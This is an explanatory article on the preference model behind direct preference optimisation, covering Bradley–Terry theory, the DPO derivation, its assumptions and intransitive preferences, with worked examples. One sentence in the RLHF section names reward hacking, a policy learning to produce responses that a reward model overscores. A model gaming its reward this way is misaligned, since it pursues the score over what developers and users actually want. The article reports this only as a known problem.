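# The preference model inside direct preference optimisation and whether its assumptions hold

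## What are preference data, and how does the Bradley–Terry model describe them?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues in May 2023, adjusts a language model after its main training on text so that it gives the kind of response people prefer. Each preference comparison in the data consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label marking the better one. DPO learns from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952. This model assumes that every response has one hidden score, and that the probability of one response being preferred to another depends only on the difference between their scores. Researchers disagree about how well real comparisons fit this model and how much a poor fit harms the trained language model.

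### Policies and preference pairs

A language model produces text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and each token has a probability given the prompt and the tokens before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x) in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025). A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example responses. A frozen copy of that model serves as the reference policy, π_ref, which developers use to measure how far training has moved the policy. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y_w (w for "winning") and a rejected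 response y_l (l for "losing"). It records which response won, but not by how much.

Nobody can write down a loss function (the formula whose value training reduces) that measures how good an answer is. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), this is why developers collect preferences and train on them as a proxy.

According to Stanford's *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of an online textbook on learning from preferences, ratings record how much better one text is than another as well as which is better, but they have calibration problems. One annotator's 7 may be another's 5, and the same annotator may grow stricter over an afternoon. Choosing between two texts avoids these problems because it involves no scale.

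### Where the labels come from

Some preference labels come from people. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) describes how large companies employ full-time annotators, and how OpenAI's ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses to the same query and asks which is better. Users know what they wanted from their question, often better than an annotator could, but they have no particular reason to read both answers carefully.

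Most modern DPO uses preference labels from a strong language model rather than from people, according to Lambert's *Lecture 6* in a course on post-training (everything that follows a model's main training). The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a family of Japanese and English models collected such labels. For each prompt, they sampled four responses from their own fine-tuned model. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the highest-scoring response became y_w and the lowest y_l. They kept a pair only if the best score was above 6, the gap was at least 2, and neither final answer was more than one and a half times as long as the other. Safety prompts had a separate scale from 1 to 5. This produced about 155,000 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,000 for the 32-billion-parameter model.

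The judge in this pipeline scores responses rather than comparing them. The developers then turn the scores into comparisons, discarding the size of the gap between them. Because each response has one score, the comparisons among a prompt's four candidates cannot be inconsistent in the way that separate pairwise choices can.

Some pairs are labelled by which model wrote each response, without anyone looking at the responses. In *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) took the preferred response from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B, assuming that the large model's answer is better on the whole. For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long chain of reasoning, they added pairs judged by a GPT model. Their first attempt, with a better judge and a newer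 pool of models, brought no gain, probably because nearly all the responses were good and the pairs held little contrast. The pairs became useful once the team included answers from weak models in every set of candidates and picked the worst answer as y_l.

An automatic correctness check can also determine the label. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), part of the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases; the correct answer is y_w and the incorrect one is y_l. Ettinger and colleagues also have checkers for mathematics, code and precise instructions, but they use them in a later reinforcement learning stage, where the checker's output of 0 or 1 is the reward and no pair is needed.

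The Bradley–Terry model describes the preference probability, whose meaning depends on where the labels come from. With human labels, Cai and Li interpret it as the share of the whole population that prefers one response to the other. With an AI judge, it is the chance that the judge would give a particular verdict if asked again. When a checker or a fixed rule decides, the label never varies, so the chosen response is preferred with probability 1.

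### The formula

If 73 people in 100 prefer response A to response B, the odds in favour of A are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, log(0.73/0.27), which is very nearly 1. An even split has log-odds of 0, and a majority preferring B gives negative log-odds.

The Bradley–Terry model assigns to each response a reward r(x,y), a number that stands for how good the response is, and sets the log-odds equal to the difference of the two rewards. Written for the probability itself:

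P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x,A)) / [exp(r(x,A)) + exp(r(x,B))] = σ(r(x,A) − r(x,B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

The logistic, or sigmoid, function σ turns a difference of rewards, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. Statisticians call this kind of function a link function.

| Reward of A minus reward of B | Odds for A | Preference probability | Loss if the label says A won |
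| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.37 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.13 |
| 4 | 55 | 98% | 0.02 |

The last column is −log P, the penalty for a fitted model that gave the observed outcome probability P. The penalty is large when P is close to 0, meaning the model gave a high probability to the response that was not preferred. It approaches zero, without reaching it, as P approaches 1.

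Adding the same constant to all rewards doesn't change the preference probabilities, because each exponential is multiplied by the same factor, which cancels. The constant can even differ between prompts, since people compare only responses to the same prompt. A reward of 3 on a cooking question and a reward of 3 on a tax law question therefore need not mean equally good answers. Multiplying the rewards does change the probabilities. For example, doubling them widens a gap of 1 to 2, which raises a 73% preference to 88%.

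The model also predicts preferences between items that nobody has compared. If 73% prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the reward gaps of 1 and 1 add up to 2, so the model predicts that 88% prefer A to C. If the real figure is 60%, no three rewards can reproduce all three percentages. The assumption that reward gaps add up is strong, but it makes the model useful because a few comparisons then determine the scores of many items.

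### From Thurstone to Luce

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a "law of comparative judgment" for recovering a scale from comparisons of attitudes and sensations. In his model, the impression an item makes varies around a fixed average from one occasion to the next, and the judge picks the item that makes the stronger impression at that moment. If the impressions are normally distributed, the link function is the cumulative normal curve. After rescaling, that curve differs from the logistic by less than 0.01 everywhere, so Thurstone's model and the Bradley–Terry model make almost the same prediction for most pairs.

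Ernst Zermelo worked out the logistic version in 1929 to rank chess players in tournaments where not everyone had played everyone else, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952 as a method for analysing paired comparisons. Chess Elo ratings use the same model in different units. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so a reward gap of 1 equals about 174 points.

In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the formula from a theory of choice. His axiom is that the odds of choosing one option over another don't depend on what other options are available. It follows that each option has a positive weight and that people choose it with probability proportional to its weight. With only two options, and the logarithm of the weight as the reward, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The axiom is a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which the Stanford textbook *Machine Learning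 from Human Preferences* treats as an assumption shared by Elo and DPO. The book attributes the axiom's main limitations to differences between people.

A single number describes a chess player's strength much more neatly than it describes preferences between language model responses. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format and length among the things the number combines for language models, along with the annotator's culture and the interface used for the comparison.

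### What RLHF does with the rewards, and what DPO leaves out

Before DPO the standard way to use preference pairs was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has two stages after SFT. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over the pairs. Most pairs have a single label, so the network cannot estimate a percentage for each pair separately; it has to generalise from similar ones. Then the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average of

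r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

The subtracted term is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy, and β sets its strength. If the policy makes a response ten times as likely as the reference policy did, the penalty for that response is β × 2.3, or 0.23 units of reward at β = 0.1 and 1.15 at β = 0.5.

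This works, but Liu and colleagues point out that the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, needs a fourth network to estimate how well the policy is doing, in addition to the policy, the reference policy and the reward model. They also list instability and reward hacking as problems, the latter meaning that the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly.

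DPO trains the policy with a single loss on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a separate reward model, generating new responses during training, or reinforcement learning. Lambert writes the core of this loss in four lines of code. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry model, but fits it directly to the policy, with β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in place of the reward, so any error in the assumption about preferences directly affects the language model.

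### Where DPO is in use now

In reports from 2025 and 2026, DPO appears mostly in open models of small or moderate size. LLM-jp-4, reported in October 2026, uses DPO with β = 0.5 as its last training step, after SFT and without reinforcement learning. The *AMALIA Technical Report* (2026) describes a fully open model for European Portuguese, also trained with DPO after SFT, on a mixture of 478,000 pairs. Companies use DPO to adapt existing models with far fewer pairs; *NEMO-4-PAYPAL* (2025) reports 5,594 training pairs for a shopping assistant.

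Other training pipelines use DPO before reinforcement learning or between rounds of it. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and found that each stage improved the reasoning model. More SFT on Qwen3 32B's reasoning made their model worse, but DPO on the same texts helped when each was paired with a poor response as the rejected one. Angarano, Bertolotti and colleagues place DPO between two rounds of reinforcement learning in Domyn-Small, a reasoning model with 10 billion parameters.

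The leading open models have moved away from DPO. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists the training stages of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, MiMo Flash v2 and Nemotron 3 Ultra, and none includes DPO. Most of these recipes rely on large-scale reinforcement learning, and several involve training specialist models first, then training a single model to imitate them. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers dates the change to DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and names Olmo 3 as an exception. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one. The survey covers mainly published recipes, so it is weak evidence about the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

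Some of these recipes no longer use DPO but still use comparisons. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with a generative reward model, a language model that ranks two responses and gives each a helpfulness score. The reward model's training data include human preferences, and the report cites earlier work in which such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this kind compares every pair among the responses to a prompt. The developers aggregate the comparison results into scores because the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for each response.

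## What does direct preference optimisation assume about preferences?

DPO can merge the two stages of RLHF because the second stage, the search for a policy that scores well, has a closed-form solution. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) rearrange this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy, then substitute that expression into the Bradley–Terry model. This derivation relies on several assumptions about people, data and language models.

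### The best policy for a known reward

Suppose the reward r(x,y) of every response is known. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises the average of r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses that the policy itself generates. Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, of the average of

log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms combine into one logarithm:

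log( π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)] ).

The denominator gives every response a positive weight, but these weights don't generally add up to 1. Their sum over all possible responses to the prompt is the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Dividing each weight by Z(x) produces a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from π*, minus log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the rewards, the reference policy and β, so changing π doesn't affect it. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*, which is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. This formula is older than DPO, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) credits it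 to reinforcement learning papers from 2007 and 2019.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The weights are 0.906, 0.333 and 0.123, so Z = 1.362, and dividing by Z gives an optimal policy of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. This policy has an average reward of 0.575 and a KL penalty of 0.266, which leaves 0.309 after subtracting the penalty. The reference policy has an average reward of 0 and no penalty, so its result is 0. A policy that always answers A has a reward of 1 but a penalty of log 3, or 1.099, so its result is −0.099, slightly worse than the reference policy's.

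Nobody can compute Z(x) this way for a real language model, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 sequences of 100 tokens. RLHF therefore needs reinforcement learning to approach π*.

### Reading the reward off the policy

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and rearranging gives the reward:

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The first term measures how much more likely the response is under the best policy than under the reference policy. The second is unknown, but it is the same for every response to the prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, β log Z(x) cancels:

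P(A preferred to B) = σ( β log(π*(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − β log(π*(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)) ).

In the three-response example, this works out as follows.

| Response | Reward | Reference policy | Optimal policy | Log of the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.691 |
| B | 0 | 0.333 | 0.245 | −0.309 |
| C | −1 | 0.333 | 0.090 | −1.309 |

Each log-ratio is lower than the original reward by log Z, which is 0.309, so the gaps are unchanged. A is still 1 ahead of B, which gives the 73% preference, and 2 ahead of C, which gives 88%.

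A smaller β changes the policy but not these percentages. The policy's odds between two responses equal the reference policy's odds multiplied by the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the policy in the example favours A over B by 2.7 to 1, as the annotators do. At β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarisation, the odds are 7.4 to 1. At their default of 0.1, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the model almost always produces A rather than B, even though 27% of annotators prefer B.

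The partition function Z(x) cancels for any link function that depends only on the difference between rewards, including Thurstone's normal curve. Rafailov and colleagues also extend the derivation to rankings of several responses using the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(reward), then the best of those remaining, and so on. Z(x) again cancels because it contributes the same factor to the numerator and denominator of each probability.

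### The loss

In training, π* is the unknown. DPO puts the trainable policy π in its place and adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The implicit reward of a response is

r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

For a response of 200 tokens, this is β times the sum of 200 log-ratios, one per token, and computing it takes one pass through the policy and one through the reference policy. The loss is the average over the preference pairs of

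−log σ( r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l) ).

This is the reward model's loss with the implicit reward in place of the network's output. At the start of training the policy equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is 0, every predicted preference probability is 50%, and the loss on each pair is log 2, or about 0.69.

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats DPO as ordinary logistic prediction, with a prompt and two responses as input and the label as output. DPO predicts a win for whichever response has gained probability relative to the other since the start of training, even if that response is still the less likely of the two. If a separate number could be set for every pair, the average loss would be lowest when each number equalled the log-odds of the preference. DPO can't set the numbers separately, because each one has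 to be a difference between two implicit rewards.

### The gradient and its weight

The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which each training step moves the weights:

∇L = −β × average of σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) × [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ].

A training step goes against the gradient, so the bracket raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l. The factor in front of the bracket comes from the derivative of −log σ(z), which is −σ(−z). This factor weights each pair by the probability that the current policy assigns to the wrong outcome. The weight is 0.5 when the implicit rewards are equal, 0.12 when the reward for y_w is higher by 2, and 0.88 when it is lower by 2, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly count most. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model can degenerate.

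The weighting also explains how training on wins and losses can recover a percentage. Suppose 100 people compare A with B and 73 choose A. When the policy predicts A with probability p, each of the 73 labels for A raises the gap with weight 1 − p, and each of the 27 labels for B lowers it with weight p. The totals, 73(1 − p) and 27p, are equal at p = 0.73. When a pair has only one label, only the effect of other pairs on the shared parameters can stop the gap from growing.

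The DPO loss has no separate term for the KL penalty. In their survey of preference learning methods, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not during training. They give this as a reason why DPO overfits more easily than RLHF.

### Why the substitution loses no generality

Theorem 1 in Rafailov and colleagues' paper shows that requiring every reward to have the form β log(π/π_ref) doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent, even though it excludes some reward functions. In the example, no policy has log-ratios of exactly 1, 0 and −1, because its probabilities would have to be 0.906, 0.333 and 0.123, which add up to 1.362.

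"Direct Preference Optimization" calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x). Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences. They also lead to the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) to every reward multiplies both the weights and Z(x) by exp(f(x)/β), which leaves their ratio unchanged. Comparisons therefore can't distinguish between equivalent rewards, and RLHF can use any of them.

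According to Theorem 1, if β is positive and the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref). Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class gives this form. For example, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy over three responses, rewards of 1, 0 and −1 become 0.691, −0.309 and −1.309, and so do rewards of 11, 10 and 9. Each class has only one such member. If the implicit rewards of two policies differed by f(x), which depends only on the prompt, one policy would equal the other multiplied by exp(f(x)/β). Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, that factor must be 1.

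Language models meet the condition on the reference policy in principle, because their output layer gives every token some probability. But Raheja and Pochhi warn that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for responses that are very unlikely under the reference policy.

The theorem covers every reward function, but some patterns of preferences don't fit any reward function, such as the earlier one of 73% for A over B, 73% for B over C and 60% for A over C. No policy's implicit rewards can fit that pattern either. Wills and colleagues stress that using a larger model doesn't solve this problem.

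Theorem 1 also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, call such a policy tabular, as if it stored a separate probability for each response to each prompt. Real language models have far too few parameters for that. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a theoretical paper on preference learning, treats the two conditions separately. When the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and the family of models being trained contains the true reward, the best model in the family does as well as if it could fit each pair separately.

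### What RLHF has in common with DPO

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) identifies two approximations in RLHF. RLHF replaces pairwise preferences with a reward for each response, and it assumes the reward model remains accurate on new responses that the policy generates. DPO doesn't use a separate reward model, but it still replaces preferences with rewards.

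They also prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when the preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Every reward has a best policy, and the DPO loss of that policy equals the Bradley–Terry loss of the reward. Every policy is also the best one for its own implicit reward. The policy with the lowest DPO loss is therefore the best policy for the reward with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss, whether or not that reward describes the preferences well. The proof requires that the policy is unrestricted and that the loss reaches its minimum at finite rewards. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, dispute the equivalence when the reference policy strongly favours rejected responses.

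DPO and RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model use the same model of preference, so if preferences don't fit a single score, switching from DPO to RLHF won't by itself solve the problem. In the original experiments on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's output beat human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for RLHF. That is good evidence that DPO trains well, but the comparison doesn't test the preference model because both methods share it.

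### The assumptions

The derivation and the training data together involve six assumptions, which can fail separately.

1. Every response to a prompt has one score, and preferences depend only on differences between scores. RLHF shares this assumption. Raheja and Pochhi note that people's choices can form cycles when different qualities decide different comparisons. Even preferences with a consistent order can break the assumption, as the 73%, 73% and 60% in the example above do.

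2. The link function is logistic. RLHF shares this assumption when it uses the standard reward model loss. A different link would leave the derivation intact but change the reward gap that a given percentage implies, and with it the policy. The choice matters most near certainty. If the logistic and normal curves are scaled to agree at a 73% preference, a 99% preference means a gap of 4.6 on the logistic curve and 3.8 on the normal curve.

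3. One reward function describes all annotators. RLHF shares this assumption too. The reward r(x,y) depends on the prompt and the response, and not on who is judging. Liu and colleagues warn that this tends to favour the majority's preferences over those of minorities. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, call the Bradley–Terry model unreasonable for data pooled across annotators, although they use it for most of their own analysis. Disagreement alone doesn't settle the matter. When people compared DPO's summaries with RLHF's in the original study, they agreed with each other 65% of the time. Random variation around one shared reward could produce that figure, and so could lasting differences in taste.

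4. Labels are independent random draws from the preference probabilities. RLHF shares this assumption. In the set-up that Hu and colleagues describe, the reference policy generates two responses to a random prompt, and an annotator's choice between them follows the population's preference probability. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute the randomness to which person happens to be asked. Real labels can depart a long way from this. In one of the original DPO experiments, a sentiment classifier scored four continuations of each film review, and the higher-scoring text won in all six possible pairs, so chance played no part. DPO still achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence in that test, which used a small model, GPT-2 Large. Breaking this assumption doesn't always do visible harm.

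5. The policy can express the reward behind the preferences. This assumption is DPO's own. In RLHF a separate network holds the reward, so it can represent distinctions that the policy cannot reproduce. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives an example with three responses in which DPO never moves away from the reference policy, while RLHF with a more flexible reward model finds a better one. The advantage depends on that extra flexibility. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two methods give the same policy when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards and the best policy is within reach. In practice, developers often build both from the same network.

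6. The comparisons connect the responses that matter. RLHF needs this as well, but DPO needs it in a stronger form. Reward gaps add up only along a chain of comparisons, so if people compare only A with B, the data contain no information about C. In the three-response example, a policy with probabilities of 0.073, 0.027 and 0.900 would then fit the data as well as the optimal policy, despite answering C nine times out of ten. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues make this point about a related loss, and it applies to DPO because DPO's loss also depends only on the ratio between the two compared responses. RLHF samples from the policy during training, so its KL penalty would register the shift towards C, although its reward model would still have to guess C's reward. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem to the same effect: methods that learn from a fixed dataset need it to cover the responses of every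 possible policy, while reinforcement learning needs coverage only for the optimal one. Many datasets fall well short of either condition. The LLM-jp-4 developers, for instance, kept at most one pair per prompt, so their model had to learn from other prompts how all the remaining responses compare.

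## When can pairwise preferences be reduced to one score per response?

Arithmetic settles whether one score per response can reproduce a set of preferences. Write L(A,B) for the log-odds of preferring response A to response B, where both answer the same prompt. If every response has a reward and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then

L(A,B) + L(B,C) + L(C,A) = (r_A − r_B) + (r_B − r_C) + (r_C − r_A) = 0,

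because each reward appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So the log-odds have to sum to zero around every triple of responses.

Wills and colleagues prove that one reward per response is enough whenever the log-odds around every triple sum to zero. The reward of each response A can be L(A,O), the log-odds that A is preferred to O, where O is any fixed response to the prompt. For the triple A, B, O, the condition is L(A,B) + L(B,O) + L(O,A) = 0. Reversing a pair flips the sign of its log-odds, so L(A,B) = L(A,O) − L(B,O), the difference between the two rewards.

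The condition is harder to satisfy with more responses. With n responses there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, but only n−1 reward gaps can be chosen freely, which leaves (n−1)(n−2)/2 independent constraints. Three responses give one constraint, four give three, and ten give 36.

Checking triples is enough only when people have compared every pair. Suppose annotators compare A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A, and each response beats the next by 2 to 1. No triple is complete, so none can fail, but no four rewards fit because the log-odds around the loop sum to 4 log 2 instead of zero. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) separates inconsistency that appears only in longer loops, as here, from inconsistency that appears in triangles. A dataset with one pair per prompt, like the one used for LLM-jp-4, has no loops, so one score per response can fit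 any labels in it. But the condition applies to the preference probabilities of the whole population, including those for pairs that nobody labelled. Statisticians can test it when the same items are compared repeatedly, and *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) develops such a test.

### A consistent ranking is not enough

The earlier example of 73%, 73% and 60% had a consistent order but fitted no set of rewards. A milder case is 70% for A over B, 70% for B over C and 75% for A over C. These preferences contain no cycle, and the largest majority is for A over C, but the Bradley–Terry model requires 84.5% for that pair (odds of 49 to 9). The log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A sum to 0.847 + 0.847 − 1.099 = 0.596 instead of zero.

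Psychologists have names for weaker kinds of consistency, and *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) defines three of them. All three apply when at least half of people prefer A to B and at least half prefer B to C. Weak stochastic transitivity requires that at least half prefer A to C. The moderate form requires the share preferring A to C to be at least as large as the smaller of the other two shares, and the strong form requires it to be at least as large as the larger. Any model with one score per response and an increasing link function satisfies the strong form, because the score gap between A and C is at least as large as the gap between A and B or between B and C.

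If 70% prefer A to B and 80% prefer B to C, the possibilities for the third pair are as follows.

| Share preferring A to C | Strictest condition that holds |
| --- | --- |
| Exactly 90.3% | Bradley–Terry |
| Any other figure from 80% up | Strong stochastic transitivity |
| 70% to just under 80% | Moderate stochastic transitivity |
| 50% to just under 70% | Weak stochastic transitivity |
| Under 50% | None (a Condorcet cycle) |

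Changing the link function does not always solve the problem. Thurstone's normal curve turns 70% and 70% into 85.3%, even further from 75% than the logistic prediction. Some other increasing curve would fit those three figures, but some preferences among four items fit no increasing curve. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars that travel 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre. Comfort falls in the same order. A buyer always takes the more economical car if the difference is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise chooses by comfort, with some randomness. Car 1 then beats car 2 in 6 cases out of 8, car 3 beats car 4 in 5 out of 8, car 1 beats car 3 in 7 out of 8, and car 2 always beats car 4. In any one-score model, the first two figures mean that the score gap between cars 1 and 2 is larger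 than the gap between cars 3 and 4. The gap between cars 1 and 3 must then be larger than the gap between cars 2 and 4, but the last two figures imply the opposite. The preferences still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

Shah and colleagues also prove that this kind of misfit doesn't shrink as items are added. For any number of items from four upwards, some strongly transitive preferences have an average squared distance from every one-score model that exceeds the same constant. They cite several older experiments on human choice in which one-score models fitted badly. In one, Ballinger and Wilcox (1997) "soundly rejected" every parametric curve they tested, but usually did not reject strong transitivity.

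Strong transitivity can also be defined in a way that is easier to picture. If A ranks above B, then A beats any third item at least as often as B does. *To stay discovered* (2018) includes a proof that the two definitions are equivalent. Shah and colleagues show that preference probabilities can be estimated almost as accurately under this assumption alone as under a one-score model, although finding the best estimate may take an impractical amount of computation. In the worst case, assuming only weak or moderate transitivity leaves an error almost as large as assuming nothing.

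### What the fit converges to

Developers fit the model whether or not the condition holds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out where the fit ends up. Take one pair, for which a share p of people prefer A and the model predicts q. The average loss on that pair is

−p log q − (1−p) log(1−q).

This equals the entropy of p, which no model can change, plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted preferences:

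p log(p/q) + (1−p) log((1−p)/(1−q)).

Over all pairs, the loss is a constant plus the average of these divergences, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. Minimising the loss therefore selects the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real preferences under that weighting (a KL projection). If the log-odds condition holds and the family of models is flexible enough, every divergence can reach zero, and the fitted model matches the real preference probability of every compared pair.

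*An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) restates Ford's 1957 result, which makes the projection easy to calculate for a few responses. At the best fit, each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the example with 70%, 70% and 75%, with each pair compared equally often, the fitted figures are 66%, 66% and 79%, each off by four percentage points. The log loss is 0.004 nats per comparison above the best possible (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms), and the model still predicts the majority's choice on every pair.

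When preferences don't satisfy strong transitivity, the fitted scores can rank two responses against the majority preference. Suppose all pairs are compared equally often, and 51% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. These preferences satisfy moderate but not strong transitivity. B wins more comparisons overall than A, so B gets the higher score, and the fitted model gives A only a 40% chance against B. If strong transitivity also held, this could not happen, because A would do at least as well as B against every third response.

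Pukdee and colleagues checked the projection result on synthetic data with 16 items. They took preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model and altered them so that the model no longer held but the closest Bradley–Terry scores stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to those target scores for both the original and altered preferences. The predicted preference probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points on the original preferences and 6.6 on the altered ones. The error on the altered preferences was still falling slowly as data were added, so it had not yet reached its minimum.

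### The two-thirds cycle

In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) give an example in which two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Three equal groups of individually consistent annotators could produce these figures if one group ranks the responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B.

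Each preference has log-odds of log 2, so the sum around the triple is 3 log 2, or 2.08. If every pair is compared equally often, each response wins half its comparisons, because it wins two thirds against one rival and one third against the other. Equal scores predict those totals. Ford showed that the solution is unique, apart from adding a constant to all the scores, whenever a chain of wins leads from each response to every other. The best Bradley–Terry fit therefore predicts 50% for all three pairs.

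A model that could set each pair's probability separately would have an average loss of 0.637 nats, the entropy of a two-thirds preference. Predicting 50% gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693 nats. The excess loss is 0.057 nats per comparison, about fourteen times the figure for the orderly triple above. For DPO, equal implicit rewards mean that training leaves the relative probabilities of the three responses the same as in the reference policy.

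The fit with the lowest loss gives all three responses equal scores, so it predicts individual judgements no better than chance. Ranking A above B above C is more accurate, because it matches the majority on two of the three pairs and so agrees with 5 of the 9 individual judgements (56%).

Uneven sampling breaks the tie. If annotators compare A with B eight times as often as either other pair, the fit puts A first, C second and B last. It predicts that 57% of people prefer A to C, when only 33% do. Shifting the extra comparisons to B and C would put B first instead, even though people's preferences are the same.

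### Triangle-curl and the size of the loss

Wills and colleagues turn the log-odds condition into a measure of how badly a set of preferences violates it, called triangle-curl. For a random prompt, three responses are drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. The log-odds around the triple are added up, and the sum is squared and averaged over many draws. Squaring is necessary because going around the triple the other way reverses the sign of the sum. Triangle-curl is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The name comes from Jiang and colleagues, who borrowed "curl" from vector calculus to describe the sum around a triangle.

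Scoring each response by its average log-odds against a random opponent gives the closest fit to the true log-odds in squared error, and the remaining error is exactly one third of the triangle-curl. In the example with 70%, 70% and 75%, this method gives 65.7%, 65.7% and 78.5%, which is close to the Bradley–Terry fit but not the same. Okahara and colleagues explain that training on wins and losses instead finds the closest preference probabilities, which the link function makes a nonlinear function of the log-odds. Even perfectly balanced comparisons therefore may not recover the score part of the log-odds.

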